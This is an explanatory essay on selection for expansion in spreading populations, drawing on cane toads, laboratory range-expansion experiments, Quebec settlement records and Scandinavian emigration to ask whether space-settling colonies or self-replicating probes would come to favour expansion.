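# Selection for expansion in populations that settle space

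## What selection for expansion requires

Selection for expansion is a change in a population's make-up that occurs because some members settle new territory faster than others. Biologists have written about it since the 1980s in plants and animals that spread into empty territory. The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar idea to the settlement of other stars in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). If the idea holds there, the people, machines or civilisations that settle space might care more about expansion the longer they continue to expand.

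Suppose that ships fly at a tenth of the speed of light between stars ten light years apart, so each crossing takes a century. Some colonies build for one century before launching ships of their own, and others wait nine. If daughter colonies wait as long as their parents did, then after 10,000 years the faster line has made fifty hops and reached 500 light years from home, while the slower line has made ten and reached 100. Every settlement more than 100 light years from home then descends from colonies that launched early, though these colonies didn't have to defeat slower ones to get there.

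The leading edge consists of the outermost settled places, which have only empty territory beyond them. A colonisation wave is settlement that spreads step by step, with each colony sending out the next. A seed is whatever a colony launches to start another, whether a ship with thousands aboard or a machine the size of a suitcase. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe (after the mathematician John von Neumann), is a seed with no crew that travels to another star, builds copies of itself there and sends them on. Copying fidelity is how exactly a descendant reproduces its parent's design and goals. An expansive tendency is any inherited or copied trait, goal or habit that makes its bearer settle new territory sooner, faster or more often. The haste in the example above is one, and the long legs of Australia's invading cane toads are another.

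### Four processes that are easy to confuse

People who board a ship probably differ from people who stay at home, even before the new settlement has any descendants. This is founder selection. It can happen without inheritance, but the difference lasts only if the settlers' traits are inherited. If the children of bold settlers are no bolder than other children, the difference is gone in a generation. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, suggest that animals on separate islands may resemble one another because only strong dispersers made the crossing from the mainland, without any adaptation to island life.

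Shine and colleagues treat that filtering as one form of spatial sorting, but a single voyage filters the founders only once, while sorting at a leading edge repeats every generation. The fastest dispersers gather at the edge and, with the slower ones behind them, breed with each other. Their offspring are faster on average, and the fastest of those move on again. Shine and colleagues compare this to a race between rowing boats with crews drawn by lot. The race stops now and then, and boats that are close together swap oarsmen at random. Because the leading boats swap with each other, some of the new crews are stronger than any crew that started.

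Selection for expansion does not require some animals to leave more offspring than others. To check this, the same biologists built a simulation in which an animal's genes had no effect on how many offspring it had. They found no net selection on dispersal after 500 generations in a stable territory, but genes for high dispersal had become common at the front after 100 generations of spreading into empty space.

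Ordinary natural selection works by number of descendants, and at a real leading edge it runs alongside sorting, sometimes against it. Phillips and Perkins (2019), in *Spatial sorting as the spatial analogue of natural selection*, put both into one formula. Let W be the number of surviving offspring that a type leaves, and V the chance that each of them moves on to the next empty patch. If p is the share of the fast type at the edge, its share one step further out is

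p(next) = V(fast) × W(fast) × p ÷ [V(fast) × W(fast) × p + V(slow) × W(slow) × (1 − p)]

so whichever type has the larger product V × W takes over the edge in the end. In one set of figures from Phillips and Perkins, the slow type leaves 1.4 offspring, of which half move on, and the fast type leaves 1, which always moves on. The products are 0.7 and 1. A fast type that started as one in a hundred, and that reproduced by simple copying, would be the majority at the edge after thirteen steps, although anywhere else the slow type would outbreed it. (Luck can also make a trait common at the edge, when a handful of founders start each new outpost. Phillips and Perkins keep this separate, since it has no preferred direction.)

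Selection between civilisations differs from selection within one, which is a change in how common certain goals or traits are among that civilisation's colonies. For example, a cautious civilisation and a quick one might arise on separate planets, and the quick one might reach most of the stars between them first. The typical star would then belong to the quicker civilisation, even though no member of either had changed in character and neither civilisation need have had anything like offspring. This division of territory happens once and does not build up over generations as sorting does. Evidence for either kind of selection is not evidence for the other.

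### Wanting expansion, and expanding for some other reason

All four processes concern differences in who settles what, but none of them establishes why an agent expands. It may want more territory for its own sake, or it may expand because resources are useful for something else it wants.

Suppose one colony wants only to have as many outposts as possible, while another wants to build observatories and has worked out that it can build far more of them later if it claims the stars first. If the two launch equally good seeds at the same time, they claim equal territory, and selection will not make either more common at the leading edge. The second colony falls behind only if it diverts resources to observatories along the way or its aim slows it in some other way. People disagree about whether selection would produce settlers that value only expansion, mainly because they disagree about how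 far behind such a colony would fall.

Fast expansion is therefore weak evidence about what an agent values. It is also not good evidence of selection, because if every colony reasons its way to the same conclusion and expands at the same pace, the population spreads without changing. In *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier*, Hanson (2008) uses "personalities" to mean all the strategies, goals, plans and habits that settlers might have. The term covers both goals and behaviour, but selection acts on goals only to the extent that they change behaviour.

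### How far a trait can move in one generation

Animal and plant breeders have long needed to predict how much a trait will shift when they let only some individuals reproduce. The standard formula, the breeder's equation, appears in the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* in a form equivalent to

R = h² × i × σ

R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The trait's standard deviation is σ. The strength of selection, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation among individuals that parents reliably pass to their offspring.

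If the top tenth of dispersers found each outpost and dispersal distance is normally distributed, the selection intensity i is 1.755 (Walsh 2023, *Short-Term Selection Response*). With h² at 0.3, the next generation's average rises by 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53 standard deviations. If animals in the original population disperse 10 kilometres on average with a standard deviation of 2, the founders average about 13.5 kilometres and their offspring about 11.1. The offspring lose most of the founders' advantage because most of it came from circumstances, which are not inherited.

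A heritability of 0.3 is reasonable for animals. *The Heritability of Migration Behaviors in a Wide‐Ranging Ungulate* cites a meta-analysis by Dochtermann and colleagues that estimated heritability at between 0.24 and 0.31 for behavioural traits in general, and at 0.46 for migration and dispersal. These figures may not apply to the goals that a colony passes to its daughter colonies, which could be inherited almost perfectly or hardly at all.

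If only the top hundredth found each outpost, instead of the top tenth, i rises to 2.665 and the response to 0.80, so selection ten times as strict increases the response by only about half. Inheritance and variation matter more, because the response is zero if either is zero. If h² is zero, the founders' descendants will be average however exceptional the founders were; as Walsh remarks, there can be a great deal of selection and no response. If σ is zero, individuals don't differ in the trait, so there is no top tenth to choose.

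Breeders sometimes make a rough estimate of longer-term change by multiplying the result by the number of generations, which here would give a shift in the average of more than five standard deviations after ten generations. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* cautions that the response becomes much harder to predict after a number of generations, because selection changes the genetic variation it acts on. Over thousands of generations, the equation is useful mainly as a reminder of what must be present for selection to produce a response.

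Selection among probes that copy themselves exactly works quickly at first but cannot go beyond the best original design. Suppose a civilisation launches a thousand probes of slightly different designs, and the fastest tenth establish the next outposts. Their descendants keep the whole advantage, 1.755 standard deviations in a single round against 0.53 in the example above. But those descendants also differ much less among themselves (about a sixth of the original variance remains, for a bell-shaped trait), and each further round can only pick out designs that were already among the first thousand. Walsh notes the same trade-off in plants that breeders multiply as clones, which respond more at once but keep less variation for later. The rowing crews could improve beyond the best crew at the start because they exchanged members, whereas perfect copies exchange nothing.

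If a civilisation launches a thousand identical probes, selection for expansion does not start, because there is no variation to select from. Heritability is also undefined, since it is a share of that variation. For the probes to evolve steadily towards faster expansion, copies must sometimes differ from their parents and pass the difference on. These differences must come from either copying errors or deliberate redesign.

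### Five questions to put to every case

*The units of selection* (Lewontin 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in these rates. Lewontin held that the same logic predicts change at every level of biological organisation, which gives some justification for applying it to colonies. At a leading edge, taking new ground must be considered alongside survival and reproduction. It also matters that an edge is temporary and always moves away from the places it has passed.

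1. What varies? It could be the speed of seeds, the delay before a colony launches them, or the goals behind both. Hanson's model of a colonisation wave simply assumes that colonists' values are diverse, or at least changeable.

2. Is the difference inherited or copied? Genes, upbringing, written law and machine blueprints can all carry a tendency forward, with very different fidelity. A colony that hurried because its first harvest failed has nothing of the kind to hand on.

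3. Do the bearers take more new ground? The product V × W is the right test. Seeds that leave early and mostly die on the way may do worse than seeds that leave late. The colonies must also be free to act on their differences: Hanson makes the eventual mix of personalities depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

4. For how many generations? Distance per hop decides this more than total distance does. A wave that crosses 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, in hops of ten light years goes through ten thousand generations; in hops of 10,000 light years it goes through ten. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, draws this contrast between Hanson's short hops, with numerous generations on which selection could act, and long-range colonisation, which has few.

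5. Does the tendency last once the edge has moved on? Spatial sorting keeps going only while there is empty territory to spread into, and Hanson himself points out that most of a colonised universe should eventually lie far behind the frontier. In animals the tendency to disperse weakens after the edge has passed. Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips (2016), in *After the games are over*, modelled a fast and a slow type and concluded that dispersal can fall below its level before the expansion only if moving fast comes at some cost to life-history traits such as survival and reproduction. For a colony of hasty settlers the equivalent would be some cost of haste that is still there when the nearby stars are all taken.

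## Cane toads and laboratory populations: evolution at a moving edge

The cane toad, *Rhinella marina*, is a large toxic toad from South America, and its spread across Australia is the most closely studied case of evolution at a leading edge. People took the species to Hawai'i in 1932 and from there to north-eastern Queensland in 1935, both times to control insect pests on farms. About a hundred toads were taken to Queensland, and their descendants took 70 years to reach a study site 1,700 kilometres away, according to *Immune Response Varies with Rate of Dispersal in Invasive Cane Toads*. The toads spread out of Queensland mainly north-west through the tropics and south along the coast. The north-western front advanced by less than 15 kilometres a year at first and later by more than 50, as Shine, Alford and colleagues report in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella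 marina)* (2021). The southern front has advanced by less than 10 kilometres a year.

The acceleration was already clear in 2006, when Phillips, Brown, Webb and Shine published *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* in Nature. Their chart of the toads' rate of advance since 1935, reproduced in the blog post *Welcome, toad overlords* (2006), shows a rising trend that fits the records closely (r² = 0.92). They also studied toads at the front, then about 60 kilometres from Darwin. Shine told reporters, in remarks carried by The Register (2006), that longer-legged toads moved faster and arrived first, and that toads at the front had longer legs than those in older populations.

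A front can also speed up for other reasons, such as reaching better country, so it is important to measure how far individual animals move. Shine and his co-authors pooled 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. Toads in French Guiana (part of the native range), Hawai'i and eastern Australia mostly stay close to home, while in tropical Australia the distance a toad covers in a day rose from about 20 metres to about 200 as the invasion went on. The French Guiana figures rule out the possibility, left open by comparisons within Australia, that the older populations had slowed down while the front stayed as it was.

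Longer legs are only a small part of how toads at the front differ from others. Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), in *It is lonely at the front*, found that relative leg length fell as the toads crossed Australia and rose again only near the front. Front toads also seem to have more endurance than toads from a long-settled area but no more speed, as Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010) reported in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*. They also follow straighter paths. Shine compared this to having a compass in *Quick-moving toads take the straight and narrow path* (Science News, 2014), but Brown, Phillips and Shine (2015), in *Directional dispersal has not evolved during the cane toad invasion*, found no evolved preference for one compass heading, which a toad doesn't need in order to travel straight.

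Toads often return to a good daytime shelter. Losing this habit was probably the first change, and a simpler one than the others. Tracking data suggest that the spreading toads stopped returning to their shelters before they began to travel further each night.

### Evidence that young toads inherit the difference

In a common-garden experiment, biologists raise the offspring of different populations under the same conditions, so any remaining difference must come from the parents. When Phillips, Brown and Shine did this in *Evolutionarily accelerated invasions* (2010), toads with parents from the front dispersed faster than toads with parents from the core of the range. *The accelerating anuran* reports that front and core toads hop differently even when raised in captivity. Toads from the same family also resemble each other in how straight a path they take.

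The first evidence on temperament came from wild-caught toads. Those at the front explore more and take more risks, according to *Is the behavioural divergence between range-core and range-edge populations of cane toads*, but researchers can't tell from wild-caught animals whether a toad was born bold or became bold on the way.

Toads from the same stock did not speed up everywhere. In Hawai'i, they never had thousands of square kilometres of good empty habitat ahead of them, and porous volcanic soil makes long journeys risky for an animal that dries out easily. On the southern front in Australia, cold nights slow the toads, and the front advances faster in unusually warm decades. Empty ground is therefore not enough for selection to favour fast dispersers, which must also survive when they reach it.

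### How sorting builds a faster toad

Spatial sorting brings together toads that reached the edge for different reasons. One may have unusual stamina, another may keep to a straight line, and a third may rarely return to its old shelter. Shine and colleagues explain that breeding at the edge combines such traits. Some offspring inherit stamina from one parent and a tendency to move in a straight line from the other, and can travel further than either parent did. Spatial sorting then acts on the offspring in the same way the next season.

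The genes for stamina and for straight paths were already in the population, but seldom in the same animal, so this process does not require a new mutation. Mutations can speed it up, and so can putting less energy into other functions. Some toads, for example, may reach the front because they put less energy into their immune systems.

If researchers study only the core, natural selection appears to favour toads that stay, because those that leave contribute nothing to the next generation there. This is true even if the toads that leave have just as many offspring elsewhere.

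Sorting and natural selection would both produce a front that accelerates and fills with fast dispersers, so we can't tell from the acceleration which was responsible. Shine and colleagues proposed looking for a front where the fastest dispersers have no more surviving offspring than the others. If dispersal still increases there, ordinary selection isn't the cause. In 2011 they did not have enough data to run this test on the toads, but they knew that highly dispersive toads died at a higher rate.

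### What toads at the edge give up

Later work supports a large role for sorting. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads from one tropical site during the three years after the front arrived. Toads with the long legs and narrow heads of good travellers had smaller gonads. Over that period, toads that were worse travellers and invested more in reproduction became a growing share of the population. Clarke, Shine and Phillips, in *May the (selective) force be with you*, found a similar conflict in forelimb length, which sorting and natural selection push in opposite directions. Toads at the front have relatively long forelimbs.

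Only some parts of reproduction suffer at the front. Food is plentiful where toads are few, so ordinary selection there should favour animals that mature early. *The evolution of growth rates on an expanding range edge* reports a common-garden test in which tadpoles and young toads from the front grew faster. Toads from the front probably reach breeding size sooner and then put less into breeding.

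The best-known harm linked to rapid dispersal is spinal arthritis, though biologists have disagreed about its cause. The first reports, in 2007 and 2008, found it to be common at the front, especially in large, long-legged toads, and attributed it to constant travel. Bower, Yasumiba and colleagues (2018), in *Spinal arthritis in cane toads across the Australian landscape*, examined more than 2,400 toads from 25 sites and attributed the pattern to tropical climate. The two groups then reanalysed the larger dataset together, comparing each population's arthritis with how fast the front was moving when it reached the site, rather than with the date of arrival. Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal*, concluded that both explanations were partly right, since arthritis is more common in the tropics, in larger toads,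 and in populations with fast-moving founders.

The evidence on whether front toads have sacrificed immune defences is more mixed. Some studies suggest that they have weaker immune function, but Selechnik, West and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of invasion history on physiological responses to immune system activation*, cite reports that front toads' blood cells engulf microbes more readily than those of core toads.

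### How fast a front moves

The standard model of a spreading population, the Fisher-KPP equation, combines growth with random wandering. If every individual wanders to the same degree, the front settles down to a constant speed:

speed = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room, and D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly wandering individuals spread apart. If r is 1 per year and D is 25 square kilometres per year, the front advances 10 kilometres a year. Quadrupling either r or D would double that speed. D rises with the square of the distance an animal covers in each step, so toads that moved twice as far each night would advance the front twice as fast.

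*Reid's paradox revisited* (2008) objects that models of range advance usually treat the distribution of dispersal distances as fixed, although sorting keeps changing it. Mathematicians have since studied a "cane toads equation", which gives each toad its own diffusion coefficient, θ, and lets θ vary between generations:

∂n/∂t = θ ∂²n/∂x² + α ∂²n/∂θ² + r n(1 − ρ)

Here n is the number of toads at place x with mobility θ. The first term on the right represents movement across the ground, with more mobile toads moving further. The second represents mutation, which makes some offspring slightly more or less mobile than their parents, at a rate set by α. The third represents population growth, which stops when the total number of toads at a place, ρ, reaches its ceiling of 1.

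*Super-linear spreading in local and non-local cane toads equations* (2015) shows that if mobility has no upper limit, the distance the front covers grows as time to the power 3/2. A rough argument explains why. Mutation and growth raise the highest mobility in the population, θ, at a steady rate, just as wandering and growth move an ordinary front across the ground at a steady speed. The front's speed is proportional to the square root of θ, so it increases as the square root of time, and adding up that speed over time gives the power 3/2. In four times as long, such a front travels eight times as far, while one with fixed dispersal travels four times as far.

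Competition between toads barely slows the spread. Without it, the distance the front travels by time t, in the model's units, is 4/3 × t^(3/2), and *Non-local competition slows down front acceleration during dispersal evolution* (2018) finds that competition lowers the 4/3 to about 1.315. Even this small reduction is surprising to mathematicians, because competition does not change the main term at all in related equations. *Super-linear spreading in local bistable cane toads equations* (2016) finds that fronts can still accelerate when small groups do badly, for example because mates are hard to find.

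It is less clear that real toads follow the 3/2 law. Under that law, their speed after 70 years would have been one and a half times their average speed until then. They covered 1,700 kilometres in that time, about 24 a year, so the front should have been moving at about 36 kilometres a year, but biologists measured over 50. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that something besides steadily rising mobility sped the toads up, perhaps faster growth or more suitable country. *Super-linear propagation for a general, local cane toads model* (2017) notes that the toads' actual rate of spread is uncertain, and that the power 3/2 follows from a particular assumption about how the inherited trait affects movement; other assumptions give other rates.

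The acceleration also requires that mobility can rise without limit. If mobility has a maximum, the most mobile types come to dominate the edge, further mutations can't improve on them, and the front settles to a constant speed no greater than 2√(rθ), with θ at its maximum. Toads are limited by their stamina and ships by the speed of light. Sorting would still favour faster travellers until they reached the maximum, and could afterwards favour colonies that launch sooner, but the wave as a whole would approach a fixed speed.

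Even without a physical limit on mobility, a death rate that rises with mobility can keep the front from accelerating. Bouin, Chan and colleagues (2017) added such a death rate in *Influence of a mortality trade-off on the spreading rate of cane toads*. The front still accelerates if the death rate rises slowly with mobility, but moves at a constant speed if it rises steeply.

### Controlled experiments

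Australia's toad invasion happened once, with no control group. Measuring how much evolution adds to the speed of a spreading population requires several populations that can evolve and several that can't, all spreading through identical landscapes. Three research groups published experiments of this kind in 2016 and 2017.

In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) used thale cress, a small weed that almost always fertilises itself, so its seeds are nearly clones of the parent. They sowed 14 genotypes in equal shares in the first pot of each row and used simulated rain to help the seeds disperse. In the control rows, they replaced each new generation of seedlings with plants drawn at random from the original seed stock. This kept the number of plants in each pot the same but prevented any genotype from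 gathering at the front.

Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, put bean beetles in rows of Petri dishes connected by short tubes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish. Each row started with fifty founders, and every generation had two hours to disperse. In nine of the eighteen rows, they then mixed all the beetles and put them back at random, keeping the number of each sex in each dish the same. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, shuffled flour beetles in much the same way in an experiment with 60 landscapes.

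| Experiment | Generations | Gain in spread where evolution could occur | Variation between replicates where evolution could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thale cress, no gaps (Williams and colleagues) | 6 | 11% further | Smaller |
| Thale cress, gaps 12 times the mean dispersal distance (Williams and colleagues) | 6 | 200% further | Smaller |
| Bean beetles (Ochocki and Miller) | 10 | 8.9% further | Variance in speed 41 times as large |
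| Flour beetles (Weiss-Lehman and colleagues) | 8 | 6% faster | Variance in distance nearly twice as large |

Gains in speed are small in continuous landscapes. The 11 per cent gain for cress was only marginally significant (P = 0.06), and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the flour beetles' gain runs from 1.3 to 11.6 per cent. The beetles' traits changed more than their speed did. In low-density tests, descendants of beetles from the edge dispersed 92 per cent more than descendants of beetles from the core. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues put their measurements of dispersal and growth into the front-speed formula and got a predicted gain of at most 13 per cent. The observed gain was about 6 per cent, partly because the traits took eight generations to diverge that far.

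### Why gaps matter so much

When cress had to cross wide gaps, populations that could evolve went three times as far as controls that couldn't. The evolving populations spread about as far across gaps of 12 times the mean dispersal distance as across gaps of 4 times that distance, while the controls slowed down as the gaps widened.

A small change in dispersal could have a large effect here. Suppose that the chance of a seed travelling beyond a given distance falls off exponentially, and that one plant's seeds go 25 per cent further on average than an ordinary plant's. On continuous ground, that plant has a slight advantage. If the next pot lies beyond a gap of 4 times the ordinary mean distance, it gets about 2.2 times as many seeds across as the ordinary plant, and if the gap is 12 times the mean, it gets 11 times as many.

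Competitive ability was probably a cause as well as dispersal. A population at the edge of a wide gap has to build up its numbers before one of its seeds gets across, so plants compete in crowded pots, and genotypes that produce more seed under crowding have an advantage. Williams and colleagues found that competitive ability increased by about the same amount in every landscape, but theory predicts that it adds more to the speed of spread where there are gaps. Overall, genotypes shifted about as much on continuous ground as across gaps, so a population at an edge can evolve a good deal without spreading much faster.

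The greenhouse result is consistent with the toads' failure to speed up in Hawai'i, because gaps favour dispersal only when enough dispersers find somewhere to live. In the greenhouse, every gap had a good pot on the far side, and most of the row was still empty. A Hawaiian toad that travels far is likely to end up somewhere too dry, and its descendants have little vacant habitat to spread into.

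### Chance and harmful mutations

Sorting made the rows of bean beetles faster on average, but the two slowest rows in the experiment were also among those that could evolve. Some had even evolved shorter dispersal. This was probably because one or two beetles often founded the outermost dish. The genes those founders happened to carry, good or bad, became common in the next dish and moved on with the front, a process called gene surfing. In the shuffled rows, a new random set of genes reached the front every generation, so these chance effects did not accumulate.

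Harmful mutations can spread the same way. In a large population, natural selection steadily removes a mutation that lowers survival or fertility. At the edge, a beetle carrying one may be one of the few founders, with no healthier competitors, and its descendants then settle the next outpost. The edge population can also lose useful genes by chance through surfing.

The flour beetles may have suffered in this way. After eight generations, beetles from the edge had a growth rate 9.9 per cent lower than beetles from the shuffled populations. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues considered whether fast dispersers had put energy into movement instead of eggs, but dispersal and growth rate were almost uncorrelated among descendants of edge beetles (r = 0.08). A build-up of harmful mutations fits better, though they did not examine the genes to confirm it. Bean beetles showed no loss in reproductive rate,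 so the damage is not inevitable, at least over ten generations.

Shuffling prevents surfing as well as sorting, so if mutations did reduce growth at the edge, the measured 6 per cent is a net figure, and sorting alone might have produced a larger gain. Over many more generations, the mutations might cancel out the gain or selection might remove them, but these experiments were too short to show which.

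Thale cress showed the opposite pattern, with less variation between evolving rows than between controls. Ochocki and Miller suggest that this is because the cress was effectively asexual, so genes were not reshuffled at the front and the same few fast genotypes could take over in every row. The cress may be the closer comparison for anything that settles space by copying itself.

### When the edge has moved on

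The toads at Kelehear and Shine's site became less dispersive within three years. Radio-tracking shows a similar decline in movement. *Rapid shifts in dispersal behavior on an expanding range edge* (Lindström, Brown and colleagues, 2013) follows toads for the first eight years after they reached a site in the tropics, and Brown and colleagues cite it as evidence that dispersal rates fall after the invasion. The decline is not complete, since toads at the site in *Immune Response Varies with Rate of Dispersal in Invasive Cane Toads* still moved remarkably far eight years on.

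A bird species must be able to fly to reach a remote island, but many island birds have lost the ability. The classical explanation, which goes back to Darwin, is that birds and insects that leave a small island usually die at sea, so natural selection favours those that stay. Shine and colleagues offer another explanation, in which sorting reduces dispersal even if the individuals that leave do well on the mainland. If long-winged individuals leave, the short-winged ones that remain breed with each other, and their descendants may eventually be flightless. The ecologists Cody and Overton described a loss of dispersal in island plants too.

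A journey can thus select strongly for dispersal and be followed by selection against it. An island's founders were good dispersers, but we can infer little from that about their descendants a thousand generations later, when no empty ground is left.

### What might carry over to settlers that plan

Sorting could affect a colony that carefully plans when to launch its next ship as much as it affects a toad. But three features of the biological cases would probably work differently for colonies.

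First, planners can change their behaviour without changing their nature. Even single cells can do this a little. *Tracking Cell Movement in Two‐Dimensional, Fragmented Microcosms Reveals Dispersal Syndromes and Strategies* (2026) followed the microbe *Tetrahymena thermophila* through a small maze and found that cells that dispersed differed in shape and movement from those that stayed, although all came from one clone. A difference between front and core in a single generation is therefore weak evidence of inherited change. The same caution applies to comparisons of wild animals. For example, in *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion* (2025), Renault, Rantier and colleagues measured the walking paths and enzymes of an invading ground beetle at the front and in settled areas of the Kerguelen Islands.

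The toads suggest that flexibility may not be enough to prevent selection. Every population of cane toads, even in the native range, includes animals that will travel long distances when conditions are right. In north-western Australia, according to the 2021 tracking review by Shine and colleagues, nearly all toads now travel whenever they can, so a tendency that used to depend on circumstances has become permanent. The same could happen to settlers if those that expand only when they see a reason sometimes fail to see one. Sorting would have nothing to act on if they always saw the reason in time.

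Second, planners can send each other information. A toad can pass on its stamina only by breeding with a toad nearby, but a colony that invents a better ship could broadcast the design, and the signal would overtake any ship. If every colony adopted the best design and the same launch policy, a colony's position would no longer be related to its character. Shuffling the beetles had the same effect in the experiments. The whole wave would move faster, but sorting within it would stop. However, colonies might not want to share their designs, and they might be less willing to copy each other's goals than each other's technology.

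The third difference is how gaps are crossed. A cress seed falls where the rain and wind leave it, and only a tiny fraction of seeds clear a wide gap, whereas settlers choose a destination. If every colony can build a ship that reliably reaches the next star, small differences in range hardly matter, so selection for dispersal may be weak even though stars are much further apart than the pots in the greenhouse. Selection would act more on how soon a colony has the resources to launch. The crowded cress pots are a better guide to that, because the advantage there went partly to plants that did well at home before their seeds crossed.

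The experiments' short duration also weakens the comparison. The cress and beetles evolved for six to ten generations, mostly or entirely by rearranging variation that the founders already had. Williams and colleagues say that their results have no bearing on how fast new mutations would produce change. A wave that crosses the galaxy in short hops would use up its founders' variation early, so the experiments are a poor guide to it.

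## Human settlers: who leaves and who has descendants

Historians can follow human settlers more closely than biologists can follow toads, because churches recorded who married whom and who their parents were. Moreau and colleagues (2011) used such records from the BALSAC database to trace the settlement of Charlevoix and Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean, north-east of Quebec City. Their genealogy covers couples who married there between 1686 and 1960 and includes more than a million people. According to *Evolution during human colonizations* (2011), a summary from the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, the region's present population got most of its genes from ancestors who lived on or near the settlement front.

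Women at the front married about a year earlier than women in the core. They had 15 per cent more children, and 20 per cent more children who themselves married. Laurent Excoffier, one of the study's leaders, attributed this to the farmland still available at the front, which allowed couples to marry younger. In the core, other families already held most of the good land.

The advantage came from living at the front, so a couple with no taste for moving would have had it too if their parents had brought them there. A family line that stayed at the front for six generations, with 20 per cent more married children in each generation, would end up about three times as large as a line in the core. But selection would favour a willingness to move only if parents also passed it to their children, and the Quebec team did not measure whether they did.

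### What Quebec families inherited

Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues (2018) note in *Relaxed Selection During a Recent Human Expansion* that women's fertility was heritable at the front but not in the core. They put fertility 25 per cent higher at the front than in the core, a somewhat larger difference than the summary gives. Perhaps the shortage of land kept families in the core small however many children they were inclined to have, while family size at the front could vary.

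This resemblance between mothers and daughters need not be genetic. Austerlitz and Heyer (1998), in *Social transmission of reproductive behavior increases frequency of inherited disorders*, treat it as learned from parents. Even if it is learned, rare genes carried by the founders of large families become common when their descendants also have large families, which helps explain why certain inherited disorders are frequent in Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean.

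In Quebec as a whole, immigrants who arrived early left far more descendants than those who arrived later. In *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome*, Labuda, Harding and colleagues (2022) traced descent from mother to daughter and from father to son. Fewer than 2,900 immigrants married in Quebec before 1681. Of the people who married there between 1931 and 1960, 58 per cent of the women descended from those immigrants in the direct female line, and 40 per cent of the men in the direct male line. More than 54,000 immigrants married there in the first half of the 19th century, but less than 3 per cent of each sex descended from them in these lines.

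About six in ten of the earliest immigrants left a line that survived into the 20th century, compared with one in ten of those who arrived around 1835. If only chance were involved, the earlier lines would have survived less often, because they have had longer to die out and luck matters most in a small population. Labuda and colleagues found that a group's survival closely followed how many married children its members had, and that this number fell as the territory filled up.

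Many of the early women were *Filles du Roy*, whose immigration Louis XIV sponsored between 1663 and 1673 to increase the colony's population. Some may have been unusually adventurous, but they became the ancestors of much of Quebec partly because the king paid for their passage at the right time, which is a circumstance rather than a heritable trait.

The registers also don't track the people who moved furthest. Someone who left for the United States or western Canada appears to have no descendants, even if he has hundreds there. Labuda and colleagues think it plausible that many Quebec-born sons vanished from the early records because they had gone to explore new territory. The Quebec figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the most expansive people reproduced.

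### Harmful genes and a supposed gene for migration

Life at the front also had harmful genetic effects. Peischl and colleagues screened the ancestry of 3,916 people and gave each ancestor a score of 1/(1 + g), where g is the number of generations since the founding of the place where that ancestor had children. An ancestor in the founding generation scores 1, and one in the next generation scores a half. They then sequenced the protein-coding genes of 51 people whose ancestors had lived mostly near the front and 51 whose ancestors had lived mostly in the core.

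People with front ancestry were twice as likely to carry two copies of rare and very harmful mutations that also occur in Europe. Peischl and colleagues attribute this to the small number of parents at the front, where chance outweighed natural selection, as it may have in the flour beetles. This difference, which arose within six to nine generations, probably explains some of the recessive diseases in recently settled parts of Quebec, but it had little effect on the overall fitness of French Canadians.

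Neither the extra children nor the harmful mutations show that people at the front became keener to expand. The 2011 summary speculates that curiosity, or a desire to look over the next hilltop, may have evolved during earlier human expansions.

Some researchers have looked for signs of selection by migration in DRD4, a gene for one of the brain's dopamine receptors. Chen and colleagues reported in 1999 that long versions of the gene were more common in populations whose ancestors had migrated farther. Other work had linked those versions to novelty seeking, so the result looked like evidence that migration had selected for that trait.

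There are good reasons to doubt that migration selected for the long versions of DRD4. Gene surfing can make a variant more common with distance from Africa even if the variant has no effect on behaviour. Matthews and Butler tried to correct for this in 2011 by comparing DRD4 with genes that are probably not under selection, and the association remained. But neighbouring populations share ancestors, so a few dozen of them amount to far fewer independent cases. The link with temperament is weaker still. Munafò and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2008 and found no reliable association between the gene's length and novelty seeking. If selection did act on DRD4, it may have done so after people arrived, because the long versions were useful in their new environments or ways of life.

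### Who emigrates

There is better evidence that emigrants differ from the people they leave behind. The economist Anne Sofie Beck Knudsen studied the mass emigration from Denmark, Norway and Sweden in the 19th century. The 2021 version of *Those Who Stayed* uses records of 1.5 million emigrants and 10 million people who remained. Without personality tests for these people, Knudsen looked for signs of individualism in censuses. An earlier version, Knudsen (2019), used three signs: parents who gave their children unusual names, households consisting only of parents and children, and weak ties to the parents' birthplaces. Children from such households were more likely to emigrate later in life.

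Knudsen measured the households while the future emigrants were still children in Scandinavia, so life in America can't have produced the difference. Genes, upbringing or circumstance could still explain it. For example, parents with weak ties to their birthplace had often moved already, and their children may have learned from them how to move or had fewer relatives nearby to leave behind.

Knudsen's explanation is that leaving is easier for people who depend less on a local network of family and friends. The same study found weaker selection where circumstances made it easier to leave such a network. This suggests that emigration selected for loose attachment to home more than for a desire to settle new land. If so, selection would be weaker among passengers on a ship that carried a whole community to another planet than on one that carried strangers.

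Even a small difference in who leaves changes the emigrants much more than the population at home, so it can matter to a colony while hardly anyone at home notices. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all families are individualistic, that their children are 20 per cent more likely to leave, and that emigrants and stayers are as numerous as in Knudsen's records. Children of individualistic families would then make up about 54.5 per cent of the emigrants and 49.3 per cent of the stayers.

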